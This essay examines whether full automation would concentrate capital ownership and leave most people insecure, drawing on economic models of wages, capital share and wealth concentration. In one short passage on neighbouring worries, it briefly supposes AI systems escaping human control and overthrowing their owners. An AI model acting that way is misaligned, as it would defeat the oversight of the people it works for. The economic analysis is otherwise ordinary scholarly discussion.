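# Full automation and the prospect of a lasting capitalist dystopia

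## What is the predicted outcome, and what must be true for it to happen?

Full automation is a hypothetical state of the economy in which abundant machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, without human labour. Economists, AI developers and essayists have begun to ask what would happen to people in such an economy if the rules of private ownership were like today's. The bleakest common answer, the dystopia thesis, is that full automation would concentrate wealth and leave most people insecure, and that this order would last.

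National income divides into a labour share, which workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to owners. Capital here means everything productive other than human labour, such as factories, data centres, robots and software, along with the claims of ownership on it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025), puts the historical capital share in rich countries at between 20 and 40 percent, so most income still comes from work. Many households have little else. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 some 42 percent held no stocks. About half the wealth of the poorer half is in real estate, usually the family home. Trammell and Patel expect homes to gain very little from automation, since they play no part in making chips or robots. *The End Of Upward Mobility*, by the economist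 Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman (2026), counts roughly 3 percent of Americans in the top tenth for both wages and income from capital. Those people would lose their salaries too, but they would still have income from capital.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 households, total yearly income is $10 million, of which 65 percent goes to labour and 35 percent to capital. Every household earns the same wage, $65,000. The ten richest households together own 70 percent of the capital, and the poorest fifty own 2.5 percent. A household in the poorer half then receives $66,750 a year, including $1,750 from capital. A household in the top ten receives $310,000, nearly five times as much.

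Now let machines take over all the work and triple total income to $30 million, and leave ownership exactly as it was. The poorer household receives $15,000 and the richer one $2.1 million, 140 times as much. Nobody in this story has stolen anything, or even saved more than before. For the poorer household merely to get back to where it started, total income would have to grow more than thirteenfold. (That isn't absurd if machines can build more machines, and a good part of the disagreement is over whether such growth would come, and how soon.)

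### The terms of the argument

The example was based on the assumption that the capital share goes to 100 percent. Whether it would depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with hammers. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less, while hands become relatively scarce and earn more. Suppose the amount of capital per worker doubles. If the return on each unit of capital, relative to the wage, falls by more than half, the elasticity is below 1 and the capital share shrinks. If it falls by less than half, the elasticity is above 1 and the capital share grows. Most estimates for the United States are below 1. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robotics to push it above 1, because robots can use hammers without human hands.

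A rising capital share does not by itself show that machines are displacing people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes a warning from the economist Matthew Rognlie that much of the measured rise comes from housing and from markups, the margin firms charge over cost. Markups are often economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep an asset in use, and a monopoly can collect such rent whether or not it automates.

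The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Trammell and Patel give US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They think the figure is well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock, the kind of capital more likely to gain from automation.

Insecurity is different from inequality. An income of any size is precarious if someone else can cut it off and the person living on it has no means to defend it. Somebody with $15,000 a year from shares in her own name may be less precarious than somebody with $60,000 a year from a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of need or work), if the government can cancel the payment and the recipients can do nothing about it. People can usually defend an income through bargaining power, which is what a group can win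 because others would lose something if it stopped cooperating. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) gives the example of technology companies that cook for their engineers and do their laundry. The laundry earns the company nothing directly, but losing an engineer to a competitor is very expensive.

Finally, a stable order is one that keeps returning, over generations, to the same pattern of ownership and power after ordinary shocks such as a recession, a lost election or a foolish heir. Saying that the dystopia would be stable is a much stronger claim than saying that it would be unpleasant or would last twenty years.

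### The chain of premises

The dystopia thesis needs five things to be true:

1. Machines can do nearly all the work, and there are enough of them.
2. Wages fall, or become too small a part of income to matter.
3. Ownership of the machines stays narrow and gets narrower.
4. People without property lose their political weight.
5. Nothing that happens later undoes the result.

Concentrated wealth requires only the claims about machines, wages and ownership to hold. Insecurity also requires the claim about politics, since voters who kept their political influence could vote themselves an income and defend it. A lasting order requires all five claims. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give concentrated wealth about a 51 percent chance and the whole thesis about 33 percent. The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, but it shows how a person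 can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

People who doubt that machines can do nearly all the work often say that AI developers generalise from their own trade. The journalist Jasmine Sun made this point to the political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (2026), arguing that programming has huge amounts of training data, the relevant context is inside the computer, and anyone can check whether the code runs. Most jobs lack these features. Other doubters expect people to keep wanting human teachers and nurses. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools. In replying this way, they give up the claim that machines will replace everyone and rely on the claims about wages and politics, so their reply is only as strong as those claims.

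*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, more automation raises wages while lowering the labour share whenever that share starts above the level that maximises wages. This is a serious objection to the claim that automation must make workers poorer. It is a weaker objection to the claim that wages stop mattering, because a wage can rise and still become a trivial part of national income, and the paper also warns that a falling labour share widens inequality.

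Some people want to broaden ownership, as with the public wealth fund that OpenAI suggested in April 2026, which would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Others say that goods would become so cheap that narrow ownership would do little harm. In one model from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by about 18 percent, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without it. A model can't settle the matter, but this one shows that poor households can consume less even when total consumption rises.

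The sharpest disagreement is about politics. *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023), a forum essay, imagines 10,000 people who own all the automated capital and trade only among themselves. Strikes would be pointless because nobody wants the labour, and so would revolts against an army of robots. In a comment, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that states collect taxes by force, not through anyone's benevolence, and that citizens of a democracy keep formal power through the vote. He did not think American democracy survives mainly because labour receives some 60 percent of income instead of none. The essay's author replied that inertia might preserve institutions for a while after the mutual need that produced them is gone, but that they might then erode. The main question is whether votes have power on their own or only because governments and firms need the voters.

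Forecasts of a lasting new economic order have a poor record. Milanović and Gilman recall the political theorist James Burnham, who announced in 1941 that capitalism was finished and that managers running state-owned industry would replace it. Managers did rise, but nearly all his other predictions failed, and by the 1980s the United States again revered private property. A Chinese finance outlet, 格隆 (2026), argues in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A frightening concept is going around Silicon Valley") that elites live off monopolies of information, distribution and organisation, all of which AI is eroding. It cites Chegg, an American homework-help company that has lost over 99.5 percent of its peak market value. This is decent evidence that particular fortunes are fragile, but weaker evidence against the thesis, which allows the owners to change as long as there are few of them. Another objection to the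 system's permanence is that it would break down because nobody could afford its products.

### Where the idea comes from

Most parts of this prediction are old. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx described machinery as a competitor to the worker, "constantly on the point of making him superfluous", and as the employer's strongest weapon against strikes. In his example, a carpet maker with £6,000 of capital discharges fifty of his 100 workers and spends their £1,500 in wages on machinery, so the same capital employs half as many people. The displaced workers join what Marx named the industrial reserve army, which he thought capital needed as a pool of labour to draw on whenever business expanded. Under full automation, owners would no longer need that pool, so displaced workers would have less bargaining power than those Marx described.

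John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), called job losses that outpace the discovery of new uses for labour "technological unemployment", and judged this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in the leading countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, with perhaps a fifteen-hour working week. He spent little time on who would own the capital, though one of his examples illustrates why that matters. He calculated that £40,000 of Francis Drake's plunder, compounding at 3¼ percent from 1580, would roughly match all of Britain's foreign investments in 1930.

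In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade feared that automation would leave a few immensely rich owners and a mass of people working as their butlers and kitchen maids. He wanted to spread property widely to prevent this. Peter Frase's *Four Futures* (2016) assumes that automation succeeds and sorts the outcomes by whether resources are scarce and whether hierarchy survives. In one outcome, "rentism", there is plenty for everyone, but a few owners charge for access to it.

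Recent versions of this prediction add AI. Drago and Laine coined the term "intelligence curse" for their claim that states and firms that earn money from AI lose their incentive to invest in people, as some oil states have. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth becomes more concentrated over generations unless redistribution or a shock interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but probably right about an automated future.

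The popular name for this prospect is the "permanent underclass". *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), a New York Times essay, traces "underclass" to the 1960s, when Americans used it for factory workers left behind by post-war automation. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* recalls a harsher use in policy, for poor people who lived on welfare although they were able to work. In its current sense, the phrase means that people have a short time left to build wealth before machines replace labour, after which everyone stays in the class they are in and those who own nothing get welfare. Kyle Chayka, writing in The New Yorker, found the phrase to be partly an online joke and partly a sincere fear. Sun told Truex much the same, and added that people in their twenties in San Francisco explain their choice of job as a way to escape the underclass.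 She also reports that most economists and AI experts don't expect the scenario. The phrase is good evidence of the mood in one industry, which has a financial interest in the belief that its products will replace workers.

### Two neighbouring worries

The dystopia thesis is different from a prediction of mass unemployment during a transition. A country can go through years of layoffs and end up with nearly everyone back at work, which is what Keynes expected. The thesis could also come true without a spike in unemployment, if people kept accepting worse-paid work while income from capital grew. Layoffs in 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence for or against it. Changes in the labour share and in who owns capital would be stronger evidence.

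Rule by AI systems is also a separate scenario, since the dystopia thesis has human owners staying in charge of machines that obey them. *The benevolence of the butcher* assumes, as its author says in the comments, that AI stops near or slightly below human level, where it can work under human control but can't outwit humanity. If AI systems went far beyond that level and escaped control, the owners would lose their position along with everyone else. The thesis therefore needs AI that can replace nearly everyone and still obeys its owners. One commenter on the essay thought the machines would soon overthrow such an owner.

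## Could people still earn a living wage if machines could do every job?

Suppose a machine can do everything a particular worker does, equally well and at the same speed, and any employer can rent one for $5 an hour. An employer who pays that worker $20 an hour saves $15 an hour by switching. As more employers switch, people who lose their jobs offer to work for less, until the wage reaches $5 or nobody hires people for that job. In the past, workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, but under full automation employers can rent machines for those jobs too. The machine's rent therefore limits the wage. The limit is higher for someone who outperforms the machine, so a person who does in one hour what takes the machine three can earn up to $15 an hour.

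Living standards under this ceiling would depend on what $5 buys. If machines cut prices to a tenth of today's level, $5 would buy what $50 buys now, and a full-time worker on $10,000 a year would live like someone on $100,000 today. There is reason to expect prices to fall along with wages, because if people and machines are the only scarce inputs, employers can make everything with $5 machine-hours.

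Wages can stop covering basic needs when people need something that machines also need and that nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose a worker earns $40 for an eight-hour day and needs $25 a day for food, rent and power, and $15 for everything else. If machines cut the $15 to $1.50 and the other prices stay the same, she spends $26.50 and has $13.50 left over. But if machine owners also want land and power, and their bidding doubles the cost of her food, rent and power, she needs $51.50 a day, which is more than she earns.

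More expensive energy would also make machines more expensive to rent, which would raise the most an employer would pay a person to do the same work. But if land and energy make up nearly all of a machine's cost, their price hardly affects whether people can earn a living wage. If a machine does a person's daily work using less land and energy than it takes to feed and house that person for a day, it will cost less than a living wage whatever the price of land and energy.

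### Comparative advantage

The most popular reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may someday beat people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, because computing power (compute) is limited and human labor doesn't require any.

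In his example, an AI using a gigaflop of compute produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the AI could produce $2,000 by using the same gigaflop for electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

This doesn't get around the ceiling. It amounts to a claim that the ceiling would be high, because the rent of a scarce machine is whatever its best use would pay. Now suppose that factories turn out so many chips that the last gigaflop earns only $50 anywhere. If five human appointments are worth one with the AI, the human doctor can charge at most $10. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, exactly as before. (And a patient who wants one good appointment, and has no use for five mediocre ones, might not see her for free.)

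Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's best uses, so there is always something better for it to do. That's a good argument that the rent never reaches zero, but a living wage needs the rent to stay above a certain level. Rising demand doesn't ensure that if supply rises just as fast. Smith suspects supply will grow more slowly than demand, because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

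Korinek and Suh (2024) work through a case like this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. After a sudden burst of automation, compute earns very high returns, which attract investment until compute earns no more than any other capital, though they allow that this may take a long time. Compute is scarce now. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the peak capacity of the world's computers at 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, the world's computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. So Smith may well be right for a while, perhaps a long while, even if not about the end point.

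Even if comparative advantage holds perfectly, it guarantees only that people gain from trade, not that they earn enough to live on. Suppose a woman can make either one kilo of flour or two shirts in a day. Machines make both in huge quantities, and a shirt trades for a kilo of flour. She can make two shirts and trade them for two kilos of flour, twice what she could have made herself, but if she needs three kilos a day to live, she will still starve. The essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the general point that comparative advantage is compatible with a collapse in wages, since it implies only that people remain useful at something.

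Smith himself points out that horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but stables took up city land and horses took up human time, and both had become worth more in other uses. He thinks AI's owners could similarly bid energy out of people's reach, although he expects governments to step in. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for limits on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. The best-known market argument against falling wages therefore depends on regulation to deal with the problem that the $40 worker ran into.

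### The theorem that workers gain

A more rigorous objection comes from Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, who set out to check the claim that new technology could harm workers as a whole. They compare economies that differ only in how advanced their technology is, and prove three things:

- The average real wage is higher in the more advanced economy, provided that machines and other investment goods haven't become dearer relative to consumer goods. (In most data they have become cheaper.)
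- At least one type of worker must gain.
- If people can move freely between occupations, every type of worker gains.

In the simplest case, the proof starts with total output, which is divided between workers and the owners of capital. If the interest rate is constant, each unit of capital earns the same return after the invention as before, and each additional machine earns only what it adds to output. The extra output from the invention therefore goes to workers, because they are the one input that nobody can make more of.

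The theorem's most important assumptions are that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are competitive, and that the interest rate stays constant. Full automation threatens all three, as well as the underlying premise that labour is the scarce input. Caselli and Manning acknowledge this near the end of their paper. If robots become identical to people, labour is no longer in fixed supply, and in their model wages and the prices of all goods fall to zero. They describe this as total abundance, and add that their method can't describe how an economy would get there. The theorem can't determine what a wage of zero would buy when prices are also zero.

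The assumption about doubling fails if some resource other than labour is fixed. The paper's example is a rare earth needed to make robots. The owners of the rare earth might then collect the gains. The assumption of competition fails if technology lets firms raise their markups.

They were least worried about the interest rate, because they saw no clear reason why technology would raise it. But they were comparing economies that don't grow, and in standard models the interest rate depends on growth. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, output grows by 18 percent a year. With that paper's parameter values, the interest rate would be about 40 percent, against 4 percent in an economy without growth. Owners of capital would then take the extra output that would go to workers under the theorem.

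*Resolving the automation paradox* provides evidence from actual economies that is consistent with the theorem. It estimates that a lower labour share would raise the average wage in all twelve rich countries it covers, and that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This is good evidence about past automation but much weaker evidence about full automation. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.92 for the United States and lower for the other countries, which means that machines in those economies still need people.

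### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do any task, while machines can do more complex ones as computing improves. Production requires every task, so a shortage in one limits what the others can contribute.

At first, automation raises wages because people can concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, with more machines working alongside them. But before automation is complete, too few of those tasks remain to occupy everybody. Some people then have to compete with machines directly, and all wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. In an illustration with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 percent. Rising wages during the first 80 percent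 of automation would therefore be poor evidence about wages during the last 20 percent.

The paper then simulates several paths:

| Path | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | Rise with output, about 2 percent a year | Falls slightly |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise a little, then collapse before full automation | Heads to zero |
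| Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Heads to zero |
| A burst of automation, then a long tail of tasks that resist it | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 | Falls, then steadies |
| The 1 percent path again, with a fixed supply of something like minerals | Peak after about 10 years, fall to a machine's pay after 25 | Settles at a fixed level once capital stops growing |

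With the paper's starting values, the wage begins at about 1.4 units of output. Under full automation, it ends at 0.5 and stays there, while total output doubles roughly every four years. With a fixed resource, it ends at 0.14, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do.

I trust the shape of these paths more than the numbers. In a forum post on wages under full automation, Trammell argues that theory alone can't determine where wages would level off. Korinek and Suh get their low figure by keeping one parameter fixed while machines become perfect substitutes for people, and keeping a different one fixed could give any answer. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. In Trammell's version, the level depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot that equals one worker. If it takes a lot compared with ordinary equipment,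 much of the new wealth goes into equipment that makes people more productive, and wages rise, but if it takes little, wages fall.

### Restrepo's economy

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can eventually do any work given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't have to.

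In his model, machines end up working on every bottleneck, though people may work on some alongside them. Comparative advantage seems to imply that AI should instead specialise in some bottlenecks and leave others to people, but the amount of human work is fixed while compute keeps growing. If only people worked on a bottleneck, the rest of the economy would soon outgrow it, and it would become worthwhile to use machines there too. As in the flour and shirts example, a large enough trading partner makes both goods and sets the terms on which the small one trades.

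If machines could do every job, everyone would earn at most the cost of the compute needed to replace them. People in supplementary work would earn less than that, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work. The labour share would go to zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the combined work of all human brains worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth of national income. That result depends on the premise about compute. Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the labour share reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows forever.

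Total wages in this economy are never lower than they were before AI. Restrepo argues that some of the workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. A competitive market uses workers efficiently, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as what these workers could earn inside it.

This works only if the people in the zone need nothing but each other's labor. Restrepo's economy starts with no compute or other capital, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers already use machines before full automation, and they would have to compete with people who had better uses for those machines to rent them. I think this is the main reason the two papers disagree about wages. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument also fails if land or another resource is scarce, because the zone would have to compete for that too. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of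 such resources, and that even if it didn't, wages and income from land combined would still rise. That is a fair answer for workers who own land but a weak one for tenants, who receive none of the income from it.

Wages during the transition to full automation depend on what limits it. If compute is the limit, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is know-how, each breakthrough automates a task all at once, and when machines have taken over every task a group of workers can do, those workers' pay drops to the cost of replacing them. Total wages can then jump down as well as up.

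### Rising wages with a vanishing share

Trammell gives an example in which wages keep rising while labour's share of output falls toward zero. Output is (√K + √L)², where K is effective capital and L is effective labour, so machines can produce without people, but people still add to output. If labour stays at 1 and capital starts at 1, output is 4 and the wage is 2, half of output. When capital reaches 100, output is 121 and the wage is 11, or 9 percent. When capital reaches 10,000, the wage is 101, about fifty times its starting level, but labour's share is 1 percent.

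Trammell finds two main ways that wages could fall. In the first, people and machines are close to perfect substitutes, and the growing number of robots makes natural resources scarce. He regards this shortage as a weak force today, because only a small part of output goes to pay for natural resources, but he limits that judgement to economies not too far from the present one. An economy growing at 18 percent a year would soon be outside that range. In the second, capital becomes so productive on its own that owners move it out of the tools people work with. Wages can then head towards zero even with no shortage of land or energy, unless the tools improve fast enough to keep attracting capital.

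The models from 2026 mostly cover partial automation, and they suggest that averages will be a poor guide to individual workers' pay during the transition. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but lowers the wage only when it is above about 3. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups. Pay grows faster than GDP for people who build AI, and keeps pace with GDP for people such as nurses, whom AI helps without replacing. For people whom AI can replace, pay falls with the price of AI. Full automation would, in effect, move everyone into that last group. In the same model, these workers' wages fall less if a monopoly sells AI, because it charges more.

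In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) treat a job as a bundle of tasks that stays with a person as long as at least one task still needs a human. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer of these jobs remain, even as average pay in them holds steady or rises. Average pay among people with jobs would therefore not show the decline.

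### Work that people want from people

The cost of renting a machine doesn't cap wages for work that customers value because a human does it. A congregation that wants a human priest won't accept a machine at any rent. The wage for such work depends on how much people with money will spend on it and how many other people are seeking the work. Smith imagines that if income per person reached $10 million, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

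In the earlier example, machines had raised the total income of a hundred households to $30 million. If buyers spent 5 percent of that on work they insisted a person do, each household would earn $15,000 on average, compared with the $65,000 wage it started with. Matching the old wage would take about 22 percent, or about 7 percent if total income tripled again. Growth therefore helps a great deal, provided the taste for human work doesn't fade as people get richer. An economy in which people lived on such work would also come close to the society of butlers and kitchen maids that Meade feared.

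Restrepo doubts that the taste for human work would survive. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care available because it lacked "the human touch". His argument seems right about medicine, where people mainly want the result, but it is less convincing for live music or sport. His own list of work that may stay human includes hospitality and live performance. Yet his model assumes that enough compute can always make up for a missing human touch, which is the point in question.

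Korinek and Suh consider a society that deliberately reserves some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. In their simulation, a government that wants the highest wage growth starts to hold automation back in year 14. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all it could have produced. They also doubt that the reserved jobs would stay reserved. If AI judges were fairer, it would be hard to justify keeping human ones, and a robot priest might perform slightly imperfectly so that nobody could tell it was a robot. Wages in these jobs would then depend on whether the law made machines identify themselves and whether anyone could enforce it.

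## Would ownership keep concentrating once machines do the work?

If wages become a small part of income, what people receive will depend mostly on what they own. In the earlier example of a hundred households, ownership stayed the same when machines took over all the work. In practice it would probably change, because a household living on $15,000 a year will spend nearly all of it, while one receiving $2.1 million can spend $210,000 and save the other 90 percent.

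Differences in saving concentrate ownership much faster when returns are high. If capital earns 20 percent a year, a fortune grows by 18 percent a year when its owner saves 90 percent of the income, and by 10 percent when the owner saves half. If the two fortunes start out equal, the first is about 33 times as large after 50 years. If the people saving 90 percent started with a tenth of all capital and everyone else saved half, their share would reach 79 percent over the same period. If capital earned only 4 percent, it would reach about a fifth. How far ownership concentrates therefore depends heavily on whether returns would stay high as capital accumulated.

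### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

Piketty argued that fortunes outgrow everything else because the rich save more of their income and large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones. His evidence for the higher returns included American university endowments, the largest of which earned the most between 1980 and 2010. He thought large funds could hire better managers and had access to more kinds of investment.

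Most economists accepted both observations but rejected the conclusion, because the return on capital has tended to fall as capital accumulates. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they earn less than before and everyone else gains.

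A standard formula for total output Y makes this precise:

Y = [aK^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

K is capital, L is labour, s is the elasticity of substitution, and a sets how much capital matters. An extra unit of capital adds a(Y/K)^(1/s) to output, and in a competitive market that is also what its owner earns. Take a = 0.4 and start with one unit of capital per worker. Output per worker is then 1, of which the owner gets 0.40 and the worker 0.60. If the amount of capital per worker doubles, the result depends on s:

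| Elasticity s | Return on each unit of capital | Wage | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 25% |
| 0.92 (the US estimate given earlier) | 0.25 | 0.81 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 51% |

With s at 0.5, the owners have twice as much capital but less total income, like the oasis owners. With s at 0.92, their total income rises, but the worker's rises faster. The correction at that level is quite weak, and capital's share stays roughly steady.

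Piketty's argument needed s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to be above 1. Trammell and Patel give several reasons to think it has been lower. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports a low elasticity for the United States at least. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly try to save labour. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, a 1 percent improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1 percent improvement in the workers, so inventors' focus on labour suggests that labour is the scarce input.

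Piketty's evidence for the opposite view came from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share dipped, whereas a low elasticity implies that it should have risen. Rognlie found that the dip reversed when he left out housing and properly accounted for depreciation and prices. Trammell and Patel add that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades. A few decades in two countries are also weak evidence for a claim about centuries, so the critics have the better case.

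### Why he might be right about the future

Trammell and Patel accept all this and argue that full automation removes the correction. Robots don't need human hands to work with, so capital could pile up without its return collapsing. The rich would presumably go on saving more than the poor, as they have in the past. (The argument doesn't actually need this. If any group persistently saves more, that group eventually becomes the rich.)

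Their other reason is that the best investments may stay private. Firms grow fastest when they are young, often before the public can buy shares, and in the United States private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of assets such as proprietary technology, which small investors can't easily value and which firms would damage by describing in public. In a very unequal economy, firms would also have less reason to list their shares, because the general public would have little money to invest. Differences in returns compound over time. If two people both save 90 percent of their income, but one earns 20 percent on private investments and the other 15 percent on public shares, the ratio of the first person's wealth to the second's grows sevenfold in 50 years. AI might work against this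 by making private firms easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool, and Trammell and Patel describe the outcome as a race between these opposing forces.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a stronger version of this advantage. It assumes that people who are richer when transformative AI arrives get control of more of the automated labour, and a parameter λ sets how much more. At λ = 1, control is proportional to wealth. If control depends on wealth raised to the power λ, then at λ = 2 someone ten times as rich gets a hundred times as much. The paper suggests that λ may be well above 1, but that is an assumption about a competition for that labour that nobody has seen. The model is therefore better at showing what would follow from such a competition than at showing that one is coming.

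Luck and attitudes to risk would concentrate ownership even if everyone saved equally and could buy the same investments. An investment that is equally likely to double or halve each year gains 25 percent a year on average, but a person who puts everything into it typically ends up where she started, because a doubling and a halving cancel out. If she instead puts in half her money each year and keeps the rest in cash, she gains 50 percent in a good year and loses 25 percent in a bad one, which works out at about 6 percent a year. The Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth, recommends this split. Trammell and Patel note that under idealised conditions, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly eventually own nearly everything.

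The same logic applies between countries. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by importing machines and know-how and putting underused workers to better use. Once machines don't need workers, poor countries can no longer catch up this way, and countries' relative incomes stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Oil or minerals would help some of them, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have (about half in South Africa).

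In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, the AI commentator Zvi agrees that extreme concentration follows from these premises and calls it basic math. He objects to the essay's unstated assumptions, such as that humans remain the main owners of capital and that everyone respects property claims of any size indefinitely. If either assumption fails, ownership might still be very concentrated, but not necessarily among today's rich or their heirs.

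### How far capital's share could rise

Albrecht objects instead that Trammell and Patel move too quickly from a rising capital share to one that approaches 100 percent. He finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labor and that capital's share of income will rise, but a share that climbs from 30 to 70 percent and stops is very different from one that approaches 100 percent.

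Albrecht argues that people stop adding capital once its return only just covers depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year, plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent. If depreciation is 10 percent and the reward is 4 percent, each unit of capital must return at least 0.14. In the formula above, with a = 0.4 and s = 1.5, the return falls to 0.14 at about 31 units of capital per worker. Accumulation stops there, with capital's share near 68 percent and the wage more than three times its starting level.

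With s = 3, the return never falls below about 0.25, however much capital there is. People keep accumulating, and capital's share reaches 93 percent at 100 units of capital per worker and keeps rising towards 100 percent. But if depreciation is 30 percent, the required return is 0.34, and accumulation stops at about two and a half units per worker, with capital's share near 55 percent.

The difference comes from how much capital can produce almost by itself. When s is above 1, the return on capital falls towards a floor of a^(s/(s−1)), which is 0.25 for s = 3 and only 0.064 for s = 1.5. Labour's share goes to zero only if this floor is higher than depreciation plus the reward for waiting. This means that machines, with hardly any human help, must produce enough at every scale to replace themselves and still pay their owners. That requires an elasticity above roughly 1.9 with 10 percent depreciation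 and above 6.6 with 30 percent. Both are well above the usual estimates for the present US economy, which is why Albrecht calls the endpoint extreme.

He adds that the two conditions are in tension, because the rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for people also makes last year's machines obsolete. He considers depreciation of 30 percent a year plausible for cutting-edge AI hardware, and Trammell and Patel cite the same rate for AI chips. A common rule of thumb for capital in general is 5 to 10 percent.

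This is a good objection to treating a zero labour share as the default, but it depends heavily on the 30 percent figure, which would have to apply to the capital stock as a whole. If half the stock lost 30 percent of its value a year and the other half 8 percent, average depreciation would be 19 percent. With s = 3, the limit is about 21 percent, so accumulation would still never stop. Technology would also keep improving. If inventions raised the output from any given capital and labour by 2 percent a year without making equipment obsolete faster, even the economy with s = 1.5 would pass the threshold after about 40 years. All these numbers depend on a = 0.4, which is only illustrative. Nobody knows how productive capital would be on its own in a fully automated economy.

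The other route to a zero labour share that Albrecht allows, perfect substitution, isn't enough without a great deal of accumulation. When Korinek and Suh automate everything in an economy with equal amounts of capital and labour, each gets half of income. With ten times as much capital, capital gets ten times what labour gets. (In the formula, perfect substitution makes output 0.4K + 0.6L, so the worker's wage stays at 0.6, and her share shrinks only as K grows.)

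How far capital's share of income rises matters enormously to people with little property. Suppose total income in the hundred-household example triples to $30 million as before, but capital's share stops at 68 percent. A household in the poorer half then receives about $106,000 a year, most of it wages. That is far more than it receives today and far more than the $15,000 it would receive under full automation. A household in the top ten receives about $1.5 million, which is 14 times as much as the poorer household, compared with nearly 5 times before automation and 140 times when all income goes to capital.

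### Concentration without runaway growth

Ownership of capital can keep concentrating even after capital's share of income stops rising, because some savers are more patient than others. If most families stop saving when the return on capital after depreciation falls to 4 percent, a family content with 3 percent will keep saving. Its saving pushes the return down to 3 percent, and less patient families start to sell their capital and spend the proceeds. The patient family can end up with nearly all the capital, although everyone else still has wages.

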